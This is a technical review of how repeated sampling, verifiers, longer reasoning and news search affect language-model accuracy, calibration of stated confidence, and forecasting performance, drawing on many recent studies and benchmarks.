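On a single problem, the chance of finding no solution falls exponentially with the number of attempts. Across a benchmark, the share of unsolved problems falls much more slowly, because the easy problems are soon solved and the model rarely gets the remaining ones right. On a set of 128 problems, Llama-3-8B solves the average problem 27% of the time. If every problem had that success rate, ten attempts would solve 96% of them. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that ten attempts solve only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

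Brown and colleagues found that coverage often follows a power law in the number of attempts k. The fit has the form

$$\log(\text{coverage})\approx a\,k^{b}$$

with a and b both negative for rising coverage. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, trace this to how success rates vary between problems. A power law appears when enough of the problems have success rates close to zero. In a common version of this model, the share of unsolved problems shrinks in proportion to n^(−α), where a smaller α means more very hard problems. With α = 0.5, halving the unsolved share takes four times as many samples each time. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, use the same kind of model to decide how large a model to train when users will sample it many times.

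High coverage does not always mean that a model knows the answer. Any model that sometimes says yes and sometimes says no will reach full coverage on yes-or-no questions with enough samples. Random guesses at an unseen birthday will also eventually include the right date. What the model knows limits the accuracy of the single answer it returns, but not whether the right answer appears somewhere among its samples.

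In other cases, the rare correct answers come from sound reasoning. Brown and colleagues read 105 chains that led Llama-3-8B to correct answers on GSM8K and judged 96 of them valid, including most of those on problems the model usually failed. In geometry, however, *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) reports that few of the selected correct answers had a defensible derivation. Coverage rose with more samples, but the accuracy of the chosen answer levelled off, and none of the alternative selection methods tested consistently closed the gap.

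### What a verifier changes

A proof checker or a set of software tests can identify a correct sample even when correct samples are rare. When Brown and colleagues gave DeepSeek-Coder-V2 250 attempts instead of one at real software issues, the share it solved rose from 15.9% to 56%. The benchmark defined success by the same tests that picked out the successful attempts, so 56% is the rate with a verifier that never errs, and a developer with weaker tests would get a lower one.

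Iyengar calculates how much an imperfect verifier costs. Suppose it accepts a right answer with probability τ and a wrong one with probability f, and the system returns a random accepted answer. As the number of samples grows, the chance that the returned answer is right approaches

$$\frac{\tau p}{\tau p+f(1-p)}$$

If a model solves a problem in 10% of its attempts, and a verifier accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, then one attempt succeeds 9.5% of the time, ten attempts 53%, and a hundred 68%. More samples would not raise the success rate above 68%, because wrong answers are nine times as common as right ones and the verifier lets many of them through. Cutting the rate of accepting wrong answers to 1% would raise the ceiling to 91%.

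Verifiers often make the same mistakes. Iyengar examined eight language models that judged answers to competition mathematics problems, and a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the models. Using the majority vote of nine judgements instead of a single judgement changed the final accuracy by between −0.3 and +0.1 points. On GPQA, where the judges' errors overlapped less, the same change added 1.2 points with 4 candidate answers and 4.8 points with 64.

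Tests can also become less reliable as the model improves. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. A stronger model's wrong programs are probably closer to correct, so they fail fewer tests.

A verifier trained for a particular task can choose among samples better than a vote. In *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026), a trained verifier chose among 32 samples on Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number with arithmetic. On puzzles with both right and wrong samples, the vote chose wrongly 24.7% of the time, compared with 3.1% for the verifier. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) proves more generally that drawing more samples makes a correct answer more likely to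 appear but no easier to recognise. Recognising it requires another signal, such as a test run, a proof check or a reviewer with relevant information.

### The effective number of samples

A benchmark score based on many attempts per problem can look more precise than it is. Bay and Yearick adapt a formula from survey sampling, where people from one household tend to give similar answers:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

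Here n is the number of attempts per problem, and ρ is the correlation between the correctness of two attempts at the same problem, measured across the benchmark. The effective number of samples never exceeds 1/ρ, however large n is. The correlation was between 0.41 and 0.61 in the four model-benchmark pairs that Bay and Yearick took from Brown and colleagues' data. When ρ is 0.48, ten attempts per problem are equivalent to about 1.9 independent attempts, and 10,000 are equivalent to about 2.1.

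This formula applies to estimating a benchmark's average score, not to improving the answer to one question. Attempts at the same problem are correlated because some problems are easier than others. After two or three attempts per problem, the uncertainty comes mainly from which problems the benchmark happened to include, and only adding problems can reduce it. This assumes the benchmark is a sample from a wider set of problems. If the goal is to measure the model's accuracy on those exact problems, further attempts continue to reduce the noise.

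Repeated runs on the same problem were almost independent. Bay and Yearick compared five sessions of 256 attempts on MATH-500 and estimated the correlation within a problem at 0.0007. This supports dividing the variance by n when averaging one model's probabilities over n runs. Voting accuracy levelled off because the model's most common answer was wrong on more than half of the problems.

### Different models and different prompts

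When the voters are different models, correlated errors do limit how much voting helps. Bay and Yearick cite an experiment by Kohli (2026) in which the errors of nine judge models had an average correlation of 0.39. By the formula, the nine count as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. This is still better than nine runs of one model, which all have the same bias.

The benefit of averaging in a second model's probabilities depends on the direction of its bias. If one model is 10 points too high and another is 4 points too low, their average is 3 points too high, and the squared bias falls from 0.01 to 0.0009. If both are 10 points too high, the bias stays the same.

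Models tend to fail on the same problems. Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between the success rates of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B on individual competition problems. If their failures had been independent, dividing the samples between the two models would have raised the final success rate by about 5 points, but the measured gain was 1.6 points. Of the 500 software issues in SWE-bench Verified, 26 were not solved by any of 175 submitted systems.

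Changing the prompt can remove the part of a bias that comes from the wording. Suppose a model always leans 10 points towards "yes", and the evidence supports a 60% probability that an event will happen. The model gives 70% when asked whether the event will happen. When asked whether it will fail to happen, the model gives 50% instead of 40%, which implies 50% for the event itself. Averaging the two estimates for the event gives 60%, which removes an error that would remain after a thousand runs with either wording alone.

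There is less evidence on how often this works in practice. The larger of the two gains Liu confirmed, 4.65 points, came from a setting that both reworded the question on every run and used a high temperature, and Liu did not separate the two effects. Bay and Yearick propose testing whether more varied prompts raise the level at which voting plateaus, but they have not run the test.

Rewording a question may leave most of a strong model's confident errors in place. Zhang et al. (2026), cited by Bahuguna, asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 financial questions in several wordings with the same meaning. The models answered about 90% correctly. Of their errors, 60% came on questions where the answers were at least 80% consistent across the wordings, and in 77.7% of those cases the model gave the same wrong answer every time. The two models also shared these consistent errors 3.5 times as often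 as they would have if their errors were independent, so combining the models would have corrected fewer errors than their separate accuracies suggest.

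## The effect of longer reasoning on stated confidence

Longer reasoning can change the confidence a model states in its answer without changing the answer. If a model gets 70 of 100 questions right and states 95% confidence each time, stating 70% instead would improve its average Brier score from 0.27 to 0.21.

In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) stopped a reasoning model at many points in its chain of thought and made it give an answer and a confidence. The answer was always "Cleisthenes", which was correct, but the model's confidence changed. It rose when the model recalled that Cleisthenes had created the council of 500, fell when the model considered Pericles, and rose again when it rejected Pericles. Studies have reached opposite conclusions about whether longer reasoning usually makes stated confidence more accurate, largely because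 they compared different things.

### Reasoning switched on and off

Yoon and colleagues compared six open reasoning models with ordinary models built on the same four base models. Each model answered six sets of questions and placed its confidence in each answer in one of ten bands, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The reasoning model had a better expected calibration error, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of the 36 comparisons.

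Qwen3-32B should have given the cleanest comparison because it can run with thinking on or off, but its published results with thinking on match those of a different model, QwQ, to three decimal places on all six question sets. One set of results is therefore probably a copying error. Reasoning models did better in 27 of the 30 comparisons that don't involve Qwen3.

A test on a single model gives stronger evidence. Yoon and colleagues edited the reasoning of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and asked it again for an answer and its confidence. They used TriviaQA and NonambigQA, two sets of factual questions on which reasoning hardly changes accuracy.

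| Reasoning given to the model | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA calibration error | NonambigQA accuracy | NonambigQA calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7% | 15.0 points | 45.7% | 35.9 points |
| Its full reasoning | 72.7% | 4.2 points | 49.1% | 19.5 points |
| Without "I think", "maybe" and similar phrases | 72.6% | 10.9 points | 50.0% | 26.2 points |
| Only the steps that support the final answer | 73.1% | 16.1 points | 50.0% | 34.1 points |

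The full reasoning made the model's confidence much better calibrated but raised its accuracy by only about three points. When the researchers had another model cut out the alternatives and reversals, leaving text that argued for one answer, the model was about as badly calibrated as with no reasoning at all. Its accuracy did not fall, so the alternatives had improved the confidence without changing many answers.

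Extra length alone did not reliably improve calibration further when Yoon and colleagues added "Wait," to the end of finished reasoning chains to make the models continue.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that stated confidence tracks correctness more closely in reasoning models than in ordinary models. This may be partly because reasoning models state their confidence in finer increments. Ordinary models stated a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of cases, compared with 61.1% for reasoning models. Both kinds were overconfident on some sets of questions, such as logic problems from a law school admission test.

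### One model at several effort settings

Measuring the effect of longer reasoning requires comparing the same reasoning model at different effort levels, rather than comparing it with an ordinary model. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at low, medium and high effort on five benchmarks. They conclude that deeper reasoning makes models more overconfident, but accuracy and calibration both improved on average across the benchmarks. On GPQA, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8 points and lowered calibration error by 5.5.

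Calibration can improve without stated confidence falling. For a model that is overconfident throughout, calibration error is roughly its average confidence minus its accuracy. If accuracy on GPQA rose by 10.8 points and calibration error fell by 5.5, the models' average confidence must have risen by about 5.3 points, so their calibration improved because they answered more questions correctly.

*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) reports a small experiment in which Llama-3.1-8B answered 47 trick questions under instructions ranging from "answer directly" to exploring several approaches and checking the work. Accuracy rose from 46.1% to 73.9%, while average confidence rose from 95.4% to 98.4%. The gap between confidence and accuracy halved, although the paper's subtitle describes reasoning budgets as inducing overconfidence.

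| Test | Change in accuracy | Change in stated confidence | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, average of two models, low to high effort | +10.8 | about +5.3 | −5.5 |
| Trick questions, Llama-3.1-8B, least to most reasoning | +27.8 | +3.0 | −24.8 |
| Questions wrong at every effort, o3-mini | 0 | +7 | +7 |
| Questions wrong at every effort, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 | +2 | +2 |

Confidence rose in every row, and the gap narrowed only where accuracy rose faster.

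Hiremath and Hiremath's figures are weak evidence for either side. Only 42% of the responses contained a usable answer and confidence, and a model that is unsure may be less likely to give a number. The paper also reports a calibration error of 1.5 points at the heaviest setting, where average confidence and accuracy differed by 24.5 points. This is impossible, because the calibration error cannot be smaller than that difference.

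### Looking only at wrong answers

The last two rows of the table come from Mei and colleagues' main evidence of harm. They measured each model's calibration error on only the questions it had answered wrongly at all three effort settings. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so the calibration error equals the average stated confidence. The increases of 7 and 2 points therefore mean that the models became more confident in wrong answers.

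Longer reasoning could raise a model's confidence in its wrong answers even if the model updated its confidence perfectly. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 50% confidence, and 50 are right. It then spends more tokens on a check that passes every right answer and catches 30 of the 50 wrong ones, which it corrects. Of the 70 answers that pass, 50 are right, so the model should state 71% confidence in each. On the 20 questions it got wrong both times, its confidence and calibration error have both risen from 50% to 71%. But if it is certain of the 30 corrected answers, it is still perfectly calibrated over all 100 questions, and its Brier score has improved from 0.25 to 0.14.

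A rise in confidence on persistently wrong answers does not by itself show that reasoning harms calibration. Mei and colleagues' SimpleQA result is better evidence because it covers every question. Going from low to high effort raised accuracy slightly and calibration error by much more. Thinking longer seldom recovers the obscure facts that SimpleQA tests, so the model gained too few right answers to justify its extra confidence.

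### Judgements that reasoning cannot derive

The largest reported increases in overconfidence come from questions where there is even less to work out. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 300 statements from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose scientists label their findings as having low, medium, high or very high confidence. The model had to guess the labels without seeing them. It overestimated the experts' confidence by 6% with no reasoning and by 21.3% with a reasoning budget of 384 tokens.

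A second test used the International Agency for Research on Cancer's classifications, which grade the strength of evidence that a substance or exposure causes cancer. Overestimation rose from 15.6% without reasoning to 35.6% with 320 tokens of reasoning.

Accuracy on the climate statements started at 41.7%, peaked at 45.0% with between 64 and 192 tokens, and fell to 35.7% at 768. At the largest budget, 24,576 tokens, it was back at 41.7%. With 300 statements, each figure has a standard error of nearly three points, so the early gain could be chance. The fall from the peak is less likely to be chance, but accuracy did not keep falling as the budget grew.

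Lacombe and colleagues describe this as a failure of calibration, but the experiment measured the model's estimates of how confident a group of scientists had been, not its confidence in its own answers. A model could overestimate the scientists' confidence while having appropriately low confidence in that estimate. The experiment shows that reasoning can push an estimate in one direction when the prompt contains nothing to check it against. A model can always generate another argument that a climate finding is well established, but the scientists' confidence label also depends on how much evidence they had and how far they agreed.

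Searching the web raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy to 88.3%, compared with 45.0% at its best thinking budget. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that access to evidence matters more than reasoning. Some of the gain probably comes from the model finding the reports themselves, which print the label beside each statement.

In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked nine reasoning models to estimate 400 population statistics, such as the share of Germans who are extremely conscientious, and to give a range for each that should contain the true value 95% of the time. They calculated the statistics from raw data, and the exact figures did not appear in published sources. The ranges contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. Higher reasoning effort made the ranges wider, but averaged over all the models, neither the share of ranges containing the true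 value nor the accuracy of the estimates changed significantly.

The effect of more effort varied by model. GPT-5.2's typical error fell from 70.6% at low effort to 39.0% at medium and 37.3% at high, while Claude Opus 4.5's stayed at about 23%. DeepSeek-Reasoner appeared to get worse with more effort, but at low effort it ran out of tokens and gave no usable answer to 88.8% of the questions. The few it answered were probably easier.

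A statistical correction improved the coverage of the models' ranges far more than extra reasoning did. Hobor and colleagues used 30% of the questions to measure how far each model's ranges fell short of the intended 95% coverage, then widened the ranges on the remaining questions accordingly. This brought most models close to 95%. The correction requires similar questions with known answers.

### Tasks on which longer reasoning lowers confidence

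By reasoning longer, a model can also find that its first answer was incomplete. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses problems with several right answers and asks for all of them. One type asks for every subset of a list of numbers that adds up to a target. For the numbers 1 to 5 and a target of 10, there are three: {1, 4, 5}, {2, 3, 5} and {1, 2, 3, 4}. A model that stops after two and states 95% confidence that its list is complete is overconfident, and it can find the third by searching further.

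Models with short reasoning had calibration errors above 78 points because they listed few solutions and were sure there were no more. Models with long reasoning found more solutions and stated less confidence, and their errors were at least 18 points lower. The open models among them still had errors above 56 points.

The comparison is mostly between different models, such as GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini, so differences in training may explain part of the gap. But Guan and colleagues also stopped the long-reasoning models at several points in their chains. With each extra round of reflection, the models found more solutions and became less confident. Here the chain contains real evidence about the answer, because each new solution shows that the earlier list was incomplete and gives the model good reason to doubt that the current one is complete.

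### How a chain can raise confidence without evidence

A chain of thought can make a model more confident without adding evidence. Suppose a model gives a 60% probability that a landlord will accept a shorter notice period, because landlords often like to find a new tenant quickly, and nothing else in the prompt bears on the question. If the model repeats this point five times in different words and treats each repetition as new evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the odds rise from 1.5 to 11.4 and the probability rises to 92%, although the correct probability is still 60%.

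Zhao and colleagues reported a trace in which gpt-oss-20b misdated John Mylopoulos's fellowship. The model went from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005", although it had received no new information in between. Across the traces they examined, wrong answers reappeared after their first mention, and more often in longer reasoning.

Hiremath and Hiremath offer a simple model of this process, called hypothesis lock-in. A language model settles on an answer early, and because each later token depends on the text so far, it tends to write things that agree with that answer. If it then judges its confidence by how consistent the text is, confidence rises with length but the chance of being right does not. They acknowledge that real models sometimes revise their first answer, as the 28-point rise in accuracy in their own results shows. The entrenchment scores of He and colleagues measure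 a similar drift towards the first opinion.

Both the lock-in model and Yoon and colleagues' editing experiment suggest that the content of the reasoning matters more than its length. A model has a chance to lower its confidence when its reasoning looks for alternatives, but not when it only supports the first answer. This would explain why results differ between tasks. When a problem has several solutions, alternatives are easy to find and check. When asked for an obscure date or an expert's judgement, the model can list other possibilities but has little basis for ruling them out, so it may repeat its first answer.

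Mei and colleagues tested whether a fresh copy of the model could correct the stated confidence by reading the finished chain of reasoning. The copy could change the confidence but not the answer. Asking it neutrally to reassess the confidence made the calibration error slightly worse on average. Asking it to find flaws reduced the error for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, especially on SimpleQA. Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident, and the share of its answers with confidence between 90% and 95% nearly doubled. Asking for criticism is therefore worth trying, but anyone relying on it needs to check its effect on their model.

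### The number, the answer and the wording

Studies also differ in how they measure confidence. Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, mainly used token probabilities. They added "So, the answer is" to a finished chain of reasoning and measured the probability of the option that the model chose. Across seven models and 21,500 multiple-choice questions, the estimated effect of reasoning length on this probability was mostly close to zero, and its direction varied between models.

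This is compatible with the studies in which stated confidence rose with reasoning length, because the token probability at the end of a reasoning chain is usually near 1.

Ozaki and colleagues argue that certain phrases raise confidence instead. They identified phrases associated with high probabilities, such as "looking" and "options answer", and told the models to avoid the five with the strongest association. For Nemotron, a small model from Nvidia, the calibration error fell from 41.5 to 33.4 points, but part of this improvement came from a 4-point rise in accuracy. Telling the models to use the phrases should have made them more overconfident, but the calibration error fell in five of the seven models. The instructions may have changed the reasoning in other ways, so the experiment does not establish that the phrases themselves cause overconfidence.

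Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found that three open models represent their likelihood of being right and the confidence they will state in separate directions of their activations. A model can therefore have a usable internal estimate of its accuracy but state a confidence that doesn't reflect it. Asking the models to reason and state a confidence at the same time made the mismatch worse. This effect does not apply to every model, since Yoon and colleagues' reasoning models did both in one turn and were better calibrated than their counterparts. Miao and Ungar improved calibration by reading the internal estimate with a probe and steering the stated confidence towards it.

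Repeated sampling can expose confidence that depends on a single chain. If one chain ends with a stated confidence of 92%, but only 6 of 10 fresh runs reach the same answer, the 92% probably depends on the path that chain took. Guan and colleagues tested something close to this with 32 parallel chains from Qwen3-8B. They pooled the solutions and weighted the confidence in each by how often it appeared. On timetabling problems, the share of solutions found rose from 10.0% to 49.6%, and the calibration error fell from 77.2 to 64.3 points. Choosing the chain with the median stated confidence instead raised the error to 81.1 points.

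### Guessing rates at different effort settings

Most of these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier. For models from late 2026, the closest available measure is how often they answer when they should decline. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, contains factual questions in areas such as law, health and software. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model answered wrongly, answered only partly or declined. Its net score rises with right answers, falls with wrong ones and is unaffected by refusals.

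The company publishes accuracy and net score for Claude Fable 5.2 at its three highest settings. A net score of zero means the model gave as many wrong answers as right ones, so subtracting the net score from the accuracy gives the approximate share of wrong answers, which can be used to estimate the hallucination rate.

| Effort | Correct | Net score | Wrong (calculated) | Hallucination rate (calculated) |
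|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 77% | 64 | about 13% | about 57% |
| Extra high | 78% | 65 | about 13% | about 59% |
| Max | 79% | 67 | about 12% | about 57% |

The calculated rates show no trend, though they could be off by several points because the published figures are whole numbers. Extra effort added about two points of accuracy and made the model no more or less likely to guess. By contrast, several of the 2025 models that Zhao and colleagues tested gave many more wrong answers when they reasoned longer. But those tests started from low effort, and the Fable figures do not cover the low and medium settings, where a change might be larger.

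Differences between high effort settings were equally small on an earlier version of the benchmark. Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra a net score of 44 at high effort and 43 at extra high, and Claude Fable 5.1 an accuracy of 66% at extra high and 67% at max. These scores cannot be compared with those from version 1.1, because it removed questions that had become too easy and most models score lower on it.

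Differences between models are far larger. Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 4% on version 1.1 at medium effort, more than 50 points below the rate calculated for Fable 5.2. If a score penalizes a wrong answer as much as it rewards a right one, a model should answer whenever it thinks it is more than 50% likely to be right. A low hallucination rate can therefore come from good judgement about which answers to trust, or from declining questions the model could have got right. Telling these apart requires the probability the model assigns to each answer, which the benchmark does not collect.

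## Forecasting, where finding facts matters more than deliberating

Forecasting tests collect a probability for every question and score it once the outcome is known. One question might be whether a union will call a strike before the end of December. Nobody can look up the outcome on the day of the forecast, and the facts the forecaster already has determine only a small part of it. Longer reasoning therefore helps little unless someone finds new evidence.

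### How a forecasting system works

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Several agents, each a language model that can search for news, work separately on the same question. Each agent chooses its own queries, reads the results, searches again based on them, and then estimates the probability. A supervising model looks for disagreements among the agents, runs more searches to settle them, and revises the average forecast if it is confident. A fixed formula then moves the result away from 50%, because language models tend to hedge.

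Alur and colleagues measured each step on ForecastBench, a public benchmark of questions about real events.

| Change to the system | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|
| Agents search for news | 0.1230 | 0.1140 |
| Average of ten forecasts replaces a single one | 0.1182 | 0.1140 |
| Supervisor without search replaces the average | 0.1140 | 0.1168 |
| Supervisor with search revises the average | 0.1140 | 0.1125 |
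| Formula moves the average away from 50% | 0.1140 | 0.1076 |

A supervisor that only reasoned about the ten forecasts did worse than their plain average because it gave too much weight to outliers. It beat the average once it could look things up. The formula that multiplies the log-odds by √3, which turns 60% into 67% and 85% into 95%, requires no reasoning and improved the forecasts more than the supervisor did. As the formula for repeated runs predicts, most of the gain from averaging on a larger set of questions came from the first five forecasts, with a little more by fifteen.

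The kind of search also mattered. With the better of two search services, a procedure fixed in advance scored 0.1174, and agents that could follow up on what they found scored 0.1140. With the other service, a fixed procedure scored 0.1217, hardly better than no search, which may explain why earlier studies found that search did not help. On 64 live prediction-market questions, the system scored 0.1002 with search and 0.3609 without it. Without search, it did worse than it would have by always forecasting 50%, so it was often confident and wrong about events more recent than its training data.

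### Research against judgement

FutureSearch's *Forecasting accuracy scales with research* tries to separate the effect of research from that of judgement. FutureSearch has a commercial interest in the subject, since it builds forecasting agents and enters them in public tournaments. It ran the final judgement repeatedly on the same findings, then reran the whole agent, including the research. In three comparisons, the judgement step accounted for 22% to 29% of the variance between runs. The rest came from the research, so runs that disagreed had mostly found different things.

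Suppose an agent's forecasts have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points from run to run, and a quarter of the variance comes from judgement. Averaging many judgements of the same findings can then improve the expected Brier score by at most 0.0025, while averaging many complete runs can improve it by up to 0.01. The frozen-input test measures only noise, not any bias that every judgement shares.

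FutureSearch also compared the facts that two agents found for the same questions. Among decisive facts, meaning those that nearly settle a question alone, 23.7% (95% interval 17.1–30.7%) appeared only in Claude Opus 5's research and 7.5% (4.2–11.4%) only in GPT-5.6 Sol's. The comparison covered just 32 questions.

A third experiment gave agents facts that other runs had found. FutureSearch extracted 52,000 findings from 4,517 earlier forecasts, removing the reasoning and probabilities. A typical finding was that the International Monetary Fund's calendar listed no board meeting on Lebanon before July. Each agent made its own forecast, then updated it after receiving the relevant findings that were available on the date of the question. With the full set of findings to draw on, Claude Opus 5's Brier score improved by 0.0022 and GPT-5.6 Sol's by 0.0166. Neither model's gain had levelled off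 at 52,000 findings. GPT-5.6 Sol's gain was 0.0098 with the next smaller set and 0.0019 with the one below that.

Four in five forecasts moved, by a median of two points, and 3.6% of forecasts moved by more than ten. If both forecasts are calibrated, a two-point move improves the expected Brier score by only 0.0004, while a 20-point move improves it by 0.04. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from the few questions on which the library contained something important.

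Such facts can be hard for a single agent to find. If one research run has a 5% chance of finding a particular fact, it takes 14 runs to make the chance better than even.

### Where judgement still matters

FutureSearch's claim that models judge the same findings about equally well is too strong, according to its own earlier work. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues tested four models on 1,417 questions that had already resolved. The agents searched a frozen collection of web pages, so they could not see the outcomes. In a second test, every model received the same research summaries and could not search.

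| Model | Brier score with its own research | Brier score with the same summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.153 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.141 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.156 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.165 | 0.163 |

Claude Opus 4.6 led by 0.012 when it did its own research and trailed Gemini by 0.012 when it could not, so its lead came from research. But the gap between the best and worst models only narrowed from 0.034 to 0.022 when they all had identical evidence, because they still judged that evidence differently.

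Better judgement can also come from a better model or better instructions. Replacing Gemini 3.0 Pro with Gemini 3.1 Pro, while keeping the same summaries and prompt, improved the score from 0.138 to 0.129. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.141 when it received a simple prompt instead of one with forecasting advice. The Claude agent that did its own research got the same score with both prompts.

In one of the failures that human experts examined, the agent found a crucial fact but did not use it. The question was whether Nigeria's university staff union would declare a nationwide strike of at least a week between mid-October and the end of December 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 gave a 72% chance, relying on the union president's statement that the next stage would be total. During its research, the agent noted that the same press conference included a promise to meet again before deciding, but it left this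 out of its final analysis. A stronger system gave 30%, partly because the union usually allows the government several weeks after suspending a strike. The union called no such strike.

Liptay and colleagues chose 130 forecasts for their poor scores, and the experts found serious errors of strategic reasoning in 24 of them. Typical errors were misjudging a leader's incentives or whether the leader would follow through on a plan. A second search can't correct such errors if the agent already has the relevant article.

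### Forecasts that improve only when evidence arrives

If forecasts depend mainly on evidence, their accuracy should improve as news accumulates and stay the same without it. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Forecast-Dojo* by replaying 230 events from the prediction market Polymarket. Twelve models forecast each event on several dates, with access only to news published by then. Most questions had several possible outcomes. The Brier score for these sums the squared errors over all options, so scores are higher than for yes-or-no questions. Giving every option the same probability scores 0.771.

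Tools for searching, reading and calculating improved the score of all 12 models (lower is better). GPT-5.5, for example, improved from 0.698 without tools to 0.564 with them. With tools, the models averaged 0.670 on forecasts made early in an event (its first third) and 0.606 on those made late (its last third). Without tools, their average stayed near 0.769 throughout.

Ye and colleagues used dated notes taken by other models to estimate how much new evidence had appeared between two dates. Forecasts improved by 0.007 in the quarter of intervals with the least new evidence and by 0.071 in the quarter with the most. Models that recorded more of the new evidence tended to improve more, with a rank correlation of 0.74 across the 12 models. The correlation between improvement and the number of searches was only 0.31.

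### Effort settings in research and forecasting

FutureSearch's *Higher effort settings in LLMs can reduce accuracy* reports that some models scored lower at higher effort on Deep Research Bench, a set of web research tasks such as finding a dataset or checking a claim. GPT-5 scored 49.6% at low effort and 48.1% at high, while the cost per task rose from $0.25 to $0.39. FutureSearch suggests that the model gave too little weight to good early findings and pursued marginal sources. Higher effort might still help indirectly if a model uses the extra tokens to search better.

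That pattern did not hold for later models. FutureSearch's *Anthropic is the only frontier lab where more reasoning helps performance* added Claude Sonnet 4.6, which gained 4.5 points from higher effort. By June 2026, FutureSearch's leaderboard showed a gain for an OpenAI model too:

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49.6% | 48.6% | 48.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 49.8% | | 47.9% |
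| GPT-5.5 | 48.7% | 49.6% | 54.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.4% | | 54.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.4% | 53.2% | 55.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.3% | 47.4% | 50.2% |

The benchmark has 169 tasks. If each task were scored right or wrong, every score would have a standard error of almost four points, so GPT-5's decline of 1.5 points could easily be chance. The gains of about five points for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are somewhat better evidence, but the benefit varies by model.

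In *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, Cao, Du and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.4 at low, medium and high effort on 90 Polymarket forecasting questions. They compared an ordinary agent, which searched, weighed the evidence in prose and wrote down a probability, with their system, AuditForecast, which follows a fixed procedure. The ordinary agent did markedly worse at low effort than at medium or high effort. AuditForecast's score changed much less with effort and was better than the ordinary agent's at all three levels.

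AuditForecast first looks for a standard quantitative model that fits the question, then searches for the numbers the model needs. Suppose the question is whether a share that costs $100 today will close above $105 in a month. If the share's volatility is 30% a year, a common formula for price movements gives about 29%, or odds of 0.40. The agent then looks for evidence the formula leaves out and assigns each item a likelihood ratio. Ratios of 1.5 for a competitor's strong results and 0.8 for a coming interest-rate decision would bring the odds to 0.48 and the probability to about 33%.

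The reasoning in such a forecast is mostly a short calculation, and the result depends on the inputs. If the right figure for volatility were 40%, the formula would give about 34% instead of 29%. Thinking longer would not reveal that the figure was wrong. In a test on 37 events, choosing the model before searching took an average of 11.7 searches and produced base probabilities with a Brier score of 0.0802 (lower is better). Searching first and then choosing a model took an average of 23.9 searches and scored 0.0882.

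The fixed procedure probably replaced some of the planning that the ordinary agent could do only at higher effort. The ordinary agent also searched more at higher effort, so its improvement may come from extra evidence as well as extra reasoning.

Rewording the instructions seldom helps. Schoenegger and colleagues (2025), cited by Cao and colleagues, tried 38 prompts for forecasting, and none reliably improved accuracy. Forecasting advice did improve Gemini 3.1 Pro's score in Liptay and colleagues' test, but they saw this with only one model and one set of summaries. Reasoning at length without new evidence can also make models drift towards their first opinions, as measured by the Martingale Score in forecasting and other areas.

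### News that makes forecasts worse

More evidence can lower accuracy if it is misleading. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, asked four models 150 questions, with and without ten news snippets found by searching for the text of the question. With the snippets, the models' average accuracy rose from 47% to 59% on finance and from 52% to 59% on sport, but fell from 63% to 49% on entertainment and from 68% to 58% on technology. Over all six subjects combined, only GPT-5 was more accurate with the news, by 3.3 points.

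Each subject had only 25 questions, so the figures for single subjects are rough. The study's Brier scores are also unreliable. GPT-4.1 got 88% of the geopolitics questions right but scored 0.40, when the worst possible score at that accuracy is 0.34 if a right answer means a forecast on the correct side of 50%. In some cases, the scoring probably treated a model's confidence in "no" as its probability of "yes".

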